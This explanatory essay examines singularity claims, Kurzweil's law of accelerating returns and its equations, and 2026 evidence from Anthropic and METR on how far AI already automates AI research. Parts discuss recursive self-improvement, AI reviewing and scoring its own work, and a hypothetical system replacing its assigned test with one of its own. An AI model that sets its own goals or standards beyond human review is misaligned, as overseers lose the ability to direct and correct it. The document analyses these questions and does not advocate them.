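# Singularity claims that technology will develop itself, and what they mean for the ethics of AI design

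## Where the idea of self-developing technology comes from

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technological change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow or steer. Many who expect it also expect technology to be directing its own development by then. The best known is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has made forecasts about computing since the 1980s. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, written for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2004) predicted that progress will keep accelerating when "the technology itself takes full control of its own progression".

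That sentence rests on a comparison with biological evolution. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. DNA gave living things a record of their design that later evolution could build on. Kurzweil wrote that computers show the same pattern. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004 they used workstations that worked out many details of the next generation's design, and automated factories built the result under light human guidance. If this trend continues far enough, humans will do none of the work, which is the situation Kurzweil had in mind.

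In the same short piece, Kurzweil wrote that the key to any evolutionary process is "defining the problem". He describes evolution as increasing order, by which he means information that fits a purpose, such as survival for living things or profit for a program that evolves ways to invest in the stock market. He did not say who will define the problem once technology controls its own progress. Machines might do all the design work towards goals that people chose, or they might choose the goals as well. "Full control" suggests that machines would also choose the goals, but the examples from 2004 support only the claim that they would do the design work.

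### From Butler's machines to Kurzweil's books

The idea of self-developing technology is older than the computer. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than plants or animals. He warned that people were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, though in his account people still designed the machines. He proposed destroying every machine while there was still time, but it is hard to tell how ironic he was being.

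The word "singularity" entered this discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann, whose use of it is known from his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. In a 1958 tribute, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam was paraphrasing von Neumann, and his account does not mention machines more intelligent than people.

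In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that machines could take over the design of machines. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all such activities could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That first machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote Good tend to leave out this condition. Kurzweil (2005), for example, put Good's passage at the head of a section in *The Singularity Is Near* but ended the sentence before the condition.

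In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued from the growth of computing power that machines would reach human intelligence within decades and then surpass it, a prospect he welcomed. Kurzweil says Moravec reached a similar conclusion to his own by a different route. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) gives Moravec a larger role, calling his work seminal and crediting Kurzweil with popularising it. The paper also traces the structure of both men's forecasts to Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, in which believers escape a flawed existence into a perfected one. This resemblance may help explain why the idea appeals to people, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is correct.

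Kurzweil placed the machines within a theory of history and put dates on it. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described a growing intimacy between human and artificial intelligence. In 2005 Kurzweil divided all of evolution into six epochs, according to where information resides. In the first four, it resides in atoms and molecules (physics and chemistry), then in DNA (biology), then in the neural patterns of brains, then in the hardware and software of human technology. The singularity begins in the fifth epoch, when technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, the resulting intelligence spreads from Earth until, in Kurzweil's phrase, the universe wakes up. Each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the one before it to create the next.

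Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and places the singularity in 2045. He projects that the machine intelligence people create that year will be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (itmania.hu, 2026), still held to them in September 2026.

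### Three meanings of "singularity"

By 2026 the heads of AI companies were also using the word, but inconsistently. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported that in July Altman, who runs OpenAI, thought the singularity had already arrived. But in December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. In October Jack Clark of the rival company Anthropic lectured to economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, considers it evident that the early stages are under way. Sanders notes that there is no agreed threshold for the singularity. Without one, no observation can show which of these statements is right.

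The word "Singularity" has several meanings. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three of them, each with a modest core claim and a stronger version.

Accelerating change is the meaning of "singularity" closest to Kurzweil's law. On this view, advances in technology speed up further advances, so the future will bring more change than people expect from what they have seen in their own lifetimes. In the strong version, the acceleration follows smooth curves that forecasters can use to estimate when a given technology will arrive. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) describes business leaders who use the word in a related way, for a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up.

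Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described the singularity as a point beyond which prediction fails. He had used the word in a magazine article in 1983 and in a novel in 1986, and he made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, from large networks together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. In every case, people would reach a point "where our models must be discarded", because they would be trying to predict the actions of minds better than their own. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of this claim with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict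 exactly where Deep Blue would move would have to play as well as it does.

Vinge distinguished the singularity from ordinary fast progress, which he took to be all that von Neumann had meant. Without superhuman minds, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. If he was wrong, he expected hardware progress to begin leveling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex design work. His 1993 forecast therefore already depended on automating design.

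Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky made it more precise. Intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that produces better minds creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a growing nuclear chain reaction. The process then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons until it reaches physical limits. If the average were below one, each round would yield less than the last and the process would die out.

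The three ideas support one another in their modest versions, but Yudkowsky complained that the strong versions contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend the curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of the world in 2099. This prediction requires knowledge that the event horizon would make impossible, and an intelligence explosion would make its timetable too slow.

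Kurzweil is exposed to this objection because he draws on all three. He accepts the strong version of accelerating change, including its dates, but he is ambivalent about the horizon. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that people who think they can pull the plug are under an illusion. Yet in 2005 he described seeing past the horizon as "difficult, although not impossible", for two reasons. The first is that the rate of growth stays finite, so the apparent break in history exists only for people who have not enhanced their minds. The second is that the intelligence beyond the horizon will continue human civilisation, so people today can say something meaningful about it. The second reason is weak, because humans descend from apes, and no ape could have said anything about cities or universities.

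Kurzweil uses the intelligence explosion to explain how technological change can keep accelerating. Critics had objected that acceleration must stop once change becomes too fast for human beings to think through. Kurzweil replied that machines able to do engineering will have access to their own source code and will improve their own designs, in a cycle that unaided people cannot follow. He therefore treats machine design as continuing an existing trend, whereas Good treated it as the start of something new. Kurzweil expects machines to reach human level in 2029 and the singularity to come sixteen years later, a strangely long wait if self-improvement is as powerful as in Yudkowsky's strong version. His dates make sense only if self-improvement is gradual enough to keep to that trend.

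Kurzweil also uses "technology" in an unusual sense. He expects it to become "indistinguishable from ourselves", so technology in control of its own progress would include the people who had merged with it. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he still describes putting language and purpose into a machine as "a way of us expanding who we are". On this view, people do not hand control to anything foreign, but this is reassuring only for those who merge. To everyone else, he predicts, superhuman intelligences will seem like devoted servants, though serving people will take up only a trivial part of their powers. In an imaginary conversation at the end of the book's first chapter, Charles Darwin observes that machines at human level will design their own successors. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, adds that humans "would be out of the loop", and none of the other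 speakers contradicts him.

### Will, must and should

Arguments about self-developing technology often conflate three claims. The descriptive claim is that technology will take over its own development. The stronger inevitability claim is that no human decision could prevent this. The normative claim is that technology should take over, so people would be right to allow it or help it happen.

People can predict an event without thinking it is inevitable. A doctor may correctly predict that a patient will keep smoking, even though the patient could have stopped at any time. Similarly, someone can expect companies to hand the design of AI over to AI because the companies want to, and still believe that the companies could decide otherwise.

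A writer can think the Singularity inevitable without approving of it, and Vinge is the clearest example. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because every advance in automation gives such an advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought the result might be terrible, and counted human extinction among the possibilities. But he also wrote that "we are the initiators" and are free to set the starting conditions. He compared this to choosing where to start an avalanche with a small push, and admitted that nobody may know which push is the right one.

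Altman combines the claims differently. He believes the singularity is close but is not very confident that "full RSI" would go well for people, as Sanders reports. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is the process in which an AI system repeatedly improves AI systems, including its own successors. Altman wants limits on how fast and how far this process may go. Demanding limits makes sense only if limits can work, so his position is hard to reconcile with inevitability. Butler's call to destroy the machines also assumed that people could limit technology.

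A person can also accept the normative claim without the forecast. They might think that intelligent machines would be worthier heirs than our grandchildren, but expect governments to stop anyone from building them. But if the inevitability claim is true, the normative claim loses much of its practical point, because nobody can have a duty to bring about something that will happen whatever anyone does.

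Kurzweil makes the forecast without hesitation and readily calls it inevitable. In 2005, he said that his first book had presented a future "headed inevitably" towards machines far more intelligent than people. He welcomes the singularity warmly, but with reservations. He writes that it will let people overcome the frailty of their bodies and brains, but will also increase their power to act on destructive inclinations, "so its full story has not yet been written".

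The differences between these claims matter in practice to people who design AI systems. If the inevitability claim is true, a designer who refuses to automate a decision can change at most who automates it and how. If only the forecast is true, such refusals help determine whether it comes true. If the normative claim is true, keeping the decision in human hands is a mistake, even if it looks prudent.

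## What it means for technology to develop technology, and how far AI already does

People have always used tools to make better tools, so the claim that technology will develop itself has to mean more than that. Its meaning depends on which parts of the work machines take over. In assisted design, people design a technology using existing technology. In automated execution, machines do the design work, while people choose the goals and judge the results. In automated direction, machines also choose what to build and what counts as an improvement.

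Companies already divide human work in a similar way. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how the company gives its engineers more open-ended work as they gain experience. A new engineer fixes an export button when asked. A more experienced one finds out why a network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. An AI system that did the first two tasks would still be carrying out other people's decisions. It would be directing the work only if it decided what to build.

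### Three cases

In Kurzweil's example, the computers of 2004 worked out many details of the next generation's design. This is assisted design, because engineers decided what the new chip had to do and used software to arrange and wire its components. The wiring alone would count as automated execution, because the software did nearly all of it and the engineers only checked the result. The degree of automation therefore has to be judged task by task, and the claim that AI designs AI means little until it is clear which tasks it covers.

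A program that searches for better algorithms goes further. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, runs and automatically scores each new version, and continues from the more successful ones. People don't have to think up the changes or read through the failures. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count AlphaEvolve among the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. But people wrote the scoring program, so they decided in advance how every result would be judged. Both AlphaEvolve and Kurzweil's program that evolves ways to invest in the stock market are examples of automated execution.

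Even when a program rewrites itself, people still choose the test that determines which versions survive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code) modify their own code, and the system keeps agents according to their scores on two standard programming tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that some parts of the search process stay unchanged throughout.

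An AI that picks its own research questions may not be a case of automated direction, because people may still set the goal. Suppose a company tells an AI system to raise a score on a programming test and lets it decide which ideas to study. The company has still set the goal. But if the system then concludes that the test is a poor measure of good programming, writes a different one and trains its successor on that, people are no longer setting the goal.

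Automated direction thus requires two separate abilities, choosing what to work on and deciding what counts as better, and a machine could have one without the other. Chen and colleagues divide the problem similarly. Part of setting a research direction is checking whether an idea worked, which machines can do wherever a reliable check exists. But someone must first choose which ideas are worth checking, and better checks do not help with that.

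Kurzweil's remark about "defining the problem" shows why it matters so much who sets the goal. He measures progress by order, or fit to a purpose, which he distinguishes from complexity. A better solution may be simpler than the one it replaces and contain less data, so nobody can tell whether a design is an improvement without knowing what it is for. A machine could produce a million new designs a day and make no progress in Kurzweil's sense until someone or something supplied a purpose.

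In Kurzweil's examples, a programmer gives the stock-market program its purpose, but nobody gave living things theirs. The ones that failed to survive left no descendants. Technology could take its purposes from people or from machines. It could also develop more as living things did, with competition between companies selecting the designs and nobody deciding which ones last. Technology would then escape human direction even though no machine had taken control of it.

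### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic's essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, contains the most detailed public data on how much AI contributes to building AI. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. According to Benzinga (2026), the company's August 2026 risk report described Claude's share only as a "large majority".

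Counting lines of code shows who wrote them, but not who decided they were worth writing. Even if AI wrote 100% of the code, it could still be only carrying out people's decisions about what to build.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the four years before 2025. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that people would have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, and it is unlikely that anyone would have spent that long on them.

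METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, published a note in July on what eight times the code implies for research. One of its models uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. If β is one third, it gives twice as much. METR's calculation assumes that the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. That is doubtful for part of the period, because many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and became roughly as good only in 2026.

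Anthropic's employees put the gain higher. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median responses were that AI tools made participants three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR saw reasons to doubt even these numbers. Participants had to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI, and they may have taken on work they would otherwise have skipped.

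Anthropic also runs the same test on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

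The figure of 52 depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the speedup in real training. The comparisons between models, and with a person on the same task, are more reliable. They show very fast improvement at a task for which people set both the goal and the scoring method, as they do for AlphaEvolve.

The speed test also does not show Claude improving itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines the evidence behind claims of recursive self-improvement, distinguishes loops that change the system running them from loops that improve something else. In the speed test, Claude works to improve another model's training code, and Claude itself does not change.

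In April 2026 Anthropic gave its agents more freedom and set them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

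Anthropic's test of research judgment comes closest to showing AI directing research. The company reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, in 51% of comparisons, and those of Mythos Preview in 64%.

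Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these numbers do not show that Claude has better judgment than they do. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If strong and weak moments were equally common in ordinary work, the models would win roughly four comparisons in ten. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models faced the same moments, although with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Choosing a good next step in finding out why a run crashed is also very different from deciding which runs are worth starting.

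### METR's estimate of the speedup

METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure how much faster the company's models were improving. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and results. The team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

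The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. An earlier estimate was about 1.7. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the increase to newer models that Anthropic had used only internally. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

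METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, a separate figure from the 80% of code that Claude writes. If Anthropic's speed doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. Another possible cause is the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of these models. A new type of model can speed up progress on benchmarks whether a person or a machine had the idea for it.

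Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could list what was missing, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

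Anthropic's estimates of how much AI has sped up its research are closer to METR's than the public versions suggest. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the speedup had already passed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. According to Mowshowitz, documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, gave a speedup of at least 1.5. These figures do not all measure the same thing, since Anthropic's August statement compares its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compares current progress with progress in earlier years.

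In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the kind of task behind these numbers, because benchmarks favour problems whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. Companies now train models on such problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Salvaggio accepts that the models get better at these problems, but this does not show that they are improving at everything else that building a better model requires. METR itself limits its finding to well-specified tasks. A doubled rate of progress on those tasks is strong evidence about automated execution but weak evidence about automated direction.

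### Research without a fixed score

Chen and colleagues write in their survey that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human ...". The signal may be a proof checker, a set of software tests, a model that predicts human ratings or another AI's opinion. They rank these signals from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's assessment of its own work, and find that self-improvement has gone furthest where the signal is strongest. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. By 2026, almost every new system that revised its own output relied on some external check.

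Anthropic's speed test and its experiment on supervising stronger models both had such a signal. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, on research that has none. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for computing and full access to the web, but it could not look up the answer because nobody had published it. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

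The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering had gone well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments with almost no help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own early ideas.

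The agents failed at deciding what to do when those ideas ran into problems. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had to design a way to detect when a model's data have changed in kind. It discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. Co-author Viet Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

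The agents did have something like a signal, because they could send drafts to AI reviewers, most of which kept rejecting them. The reviewers found many of the flaws that the human authors later found. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started over, even though each finished with more than half its model credits unspent. It is unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use them to train better research agents, and open-ended research would become more like the tasks at which AI already excels.

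Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. Stronger models have appeared since, so the study may understate what agents could do by the end of 2026.

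People gave the agents in this study both the research questions and the standard for a good answer. The agents still lacked the judgment to get from a question to an answer when they had no score to show whether they were getting closer. An AI system may therefore need some ability to direct its own work before it can carry out an open-ended task that somebody else has set.

Anthropic replies to such results that this kind of judgment may matter less than people think. It argues in its essay that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well, while ideas that change the field arrive years apart. If so, a company could work much faster while people still made every important decision. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody outside the companies knows how much of their work depends on open-ended research. Anthropic also describes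 a limit known in computing as Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that do not speed up eventually limit its overall speed. For example, if human decisions took 5% of the time and could go no faster, automating everything else could make the whole process at most twenty times as fast. Researchers use models of the intelligence explosion to study whether such gains can compound.

### The "self" in self-improvement

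Salvaggio mainly asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Agents that work in parallel are usually copies of the same model with the same training. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where each pass amplifies what is already there until only noise is left. Chen and colleagues describe such failures, including model collapse and diversity collapse, in which a model that learns from its own output becomes worse or less varied. Salvaggio's comparison applies to a loop with no outside correction, which is not how Anthropic builds its models. Anthropic's parallel agents did very well on the supervision problem, but they had an outside score to correct them.

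At Anthropic, the "self" that improves is the company, including its human researchers, rather than Claude alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement does not require one AI to rewrite itself. It can happen across a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, provided that the gains from one round increase the capacity to make further gains. A growing share of work done by AI does not prove that this is happening. METR's estimate is better evidence, because it suggests that better models are helping to produce the next ones sooner.

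An example from OpenAI involved fewer people, but the model was still helping them train a different model, not itself. In July 2026, the company advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page technical document accompanying the release does not mention this.

Kurzweil could accept all of this, because he expects technology to include the people who merge with it. But if technology is defined that broadly, the claim that it develops itself is almost trivial, since engineers with computers would already qualify. The claim is interesting only if whoever makes it specifies how much the people in the system still decide.

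### How far automation has gone

By late 2026, most programming at Anthropic is automated execution, with engineers directing and reviewing the work and Claude writing the code. Experiments with a fixed goal and a reliable score are also automated execution. Open-ended research lies between assisted design and automated execution, because agents can do the engineering but still need people to tell them when an approach has failed. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

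AI does not yet direct its own development. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals in both engineering and research, and the company's staff still decide which problems to work on.

However, the power to decide what counts as better is shifting sooner, because companies are giving AI the judging as well as the work. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Claude judges whether its own coding sessions have succeeded, and by that measure its success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A copy of Claude also decided whether other Claude models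 had shown better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

People set up each of these arrangements and can overrule the model's verdicts, but they can check only some of them. When verdicts come faster than anyone can read them, the model's criteria for good work become the standard in practice. Automated direction could come about this way without anyone deciding to let AI set the goals. Very few of the 1,250 papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed describe systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review. However, the survey covers only published research, and the most advanced work takes place inside companies that choose what to publish.

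## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns: the model and its record

Kurzweil made his forecast long before language models could write code. He based it on the falling cost of computing, which he traces back to the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that a chart of this trend lay behind most of his predictions. He explains the trend with the law of accelerating returns.

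### The steps of the law

Kurzweil's law starts from a feedback loop in which each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next. This feedback produces exponential growth, so computing power multiplies by the same factor every year.

As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, which speeds up the feedback. In 2001 Kurzweil argued that this spending adds a second level of growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Mathematicians call this double exponential growth.

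No single technique can keep improving at an accelerating rate forever. Kurzweil uses the word "paradigm" for an approach to a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. As the gains shrink, investors fund alternatives, and one that already works in some niche takes over. In an example Kurzweil gave in 2004, engineers in the 1950s made vacuum tubes smaller until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by about 1960 transistors were already being used in portable radios. Viewed over a long period, successive S-curves look like a single rising curve.

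Moore's law is the observation, made by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore in the 1970s, that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. Kurzweil counts such chips as the fifth paradigm of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In 2001 he expected that Moore's law would end by 2019 at the latest and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would follow.

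### The equations

Kurzweil turned the law into mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build them, and t is time. He makes two assumptions:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The constant c₁ is the computing power that each unit of knowledge yields. The expression dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and c₂ is the new knowledge that each unit of computing power adds per year. Putting the first equation into the second gives

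dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. Knowledge grows like money at compound interest, and computing power grows with it. If c₁c₂ were 0.35 per year, both would double about every two years. Kurzweil considers V = c₁W a cautious assumption because innovations multiply one another. A better circuit and a better algorithm that each double a computer's speed will together quadruple it.

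He then adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially from a starting level c₃ at a rate c₄:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

New knowledge now depends on the power of each computer and on how much computing people pay for:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

Here exp[x] means e^x, and W₀ is now a constant that sets the scale. The solution has an exponential inside an exponential. At any moment knowledge grows at the rate c₁c₂N, so doubling spending halves the time computers take to double in power.

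Even this double exponential curve is finite at every date, whereas the solution of dW/dt = W² reaches infinity in a finite time. If W starts at 1, it reaches 2 at time ½, 4 at time ¾ and 8 at time ⅞. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them happen before time 1, and W grows without limit as that time approaches. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. On the double exponential curve the doubling times also shrink, but only roughly in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. That series has no finite sum, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time.

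Kurzweil considered W² and rejected it, since finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge and the data seemed to him to fit a double exponential. He also offered an argument from networks. Bob Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, put the value of a network with n users in proportion to n². Kurzweil thinks this too high, because the internet does not become twice as valuable to each user when it doubles in size, and he prefers n log n. A similar term for knowledge gives

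dW/dt = W + W ln W

where ln is the natural logarithm. The solution is again a double exponential. (Kurzweil prints it as exp(e^t), which is too large by a constant factor, but the shape is right.) Metcalfe's n² would have led to a curve of the W² kind. In this version of the argument, then, it takes only a different guess about the value of networks to produce an infinity.

The writer Kevin Kelly objected that a smooth exponential curve has no special point that could mark the singularity. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but replied that its effects become explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". The equations cannot determine that level, so to get a date Kurzweil has to add a judgement about how much computing would transform the world.

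### The fitted formula

To fit the model to history, Kurzweil took 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century and plotted their speed per $1,000 in constant dollars on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. His line bent upwards, and he described it with this formula:

S = 10^(6 × (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 1900, the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, or one calculation in a little over a day. For 2000, it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023, it is 6 × 3.4^1.23 − 11, or about 16, which gives 10^16 calculations per second. For 2026, it is about 17, which gives 10^17. The doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and less than eleven months in 2026.

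In his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what a human brain does. By his formula, $1,000 would buy enough computing power for one brain by about 2023 and for ten billion brains by about 2049. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he is more cautious about the near future in the book's main text, where he expects $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, several years later than the formula gives.

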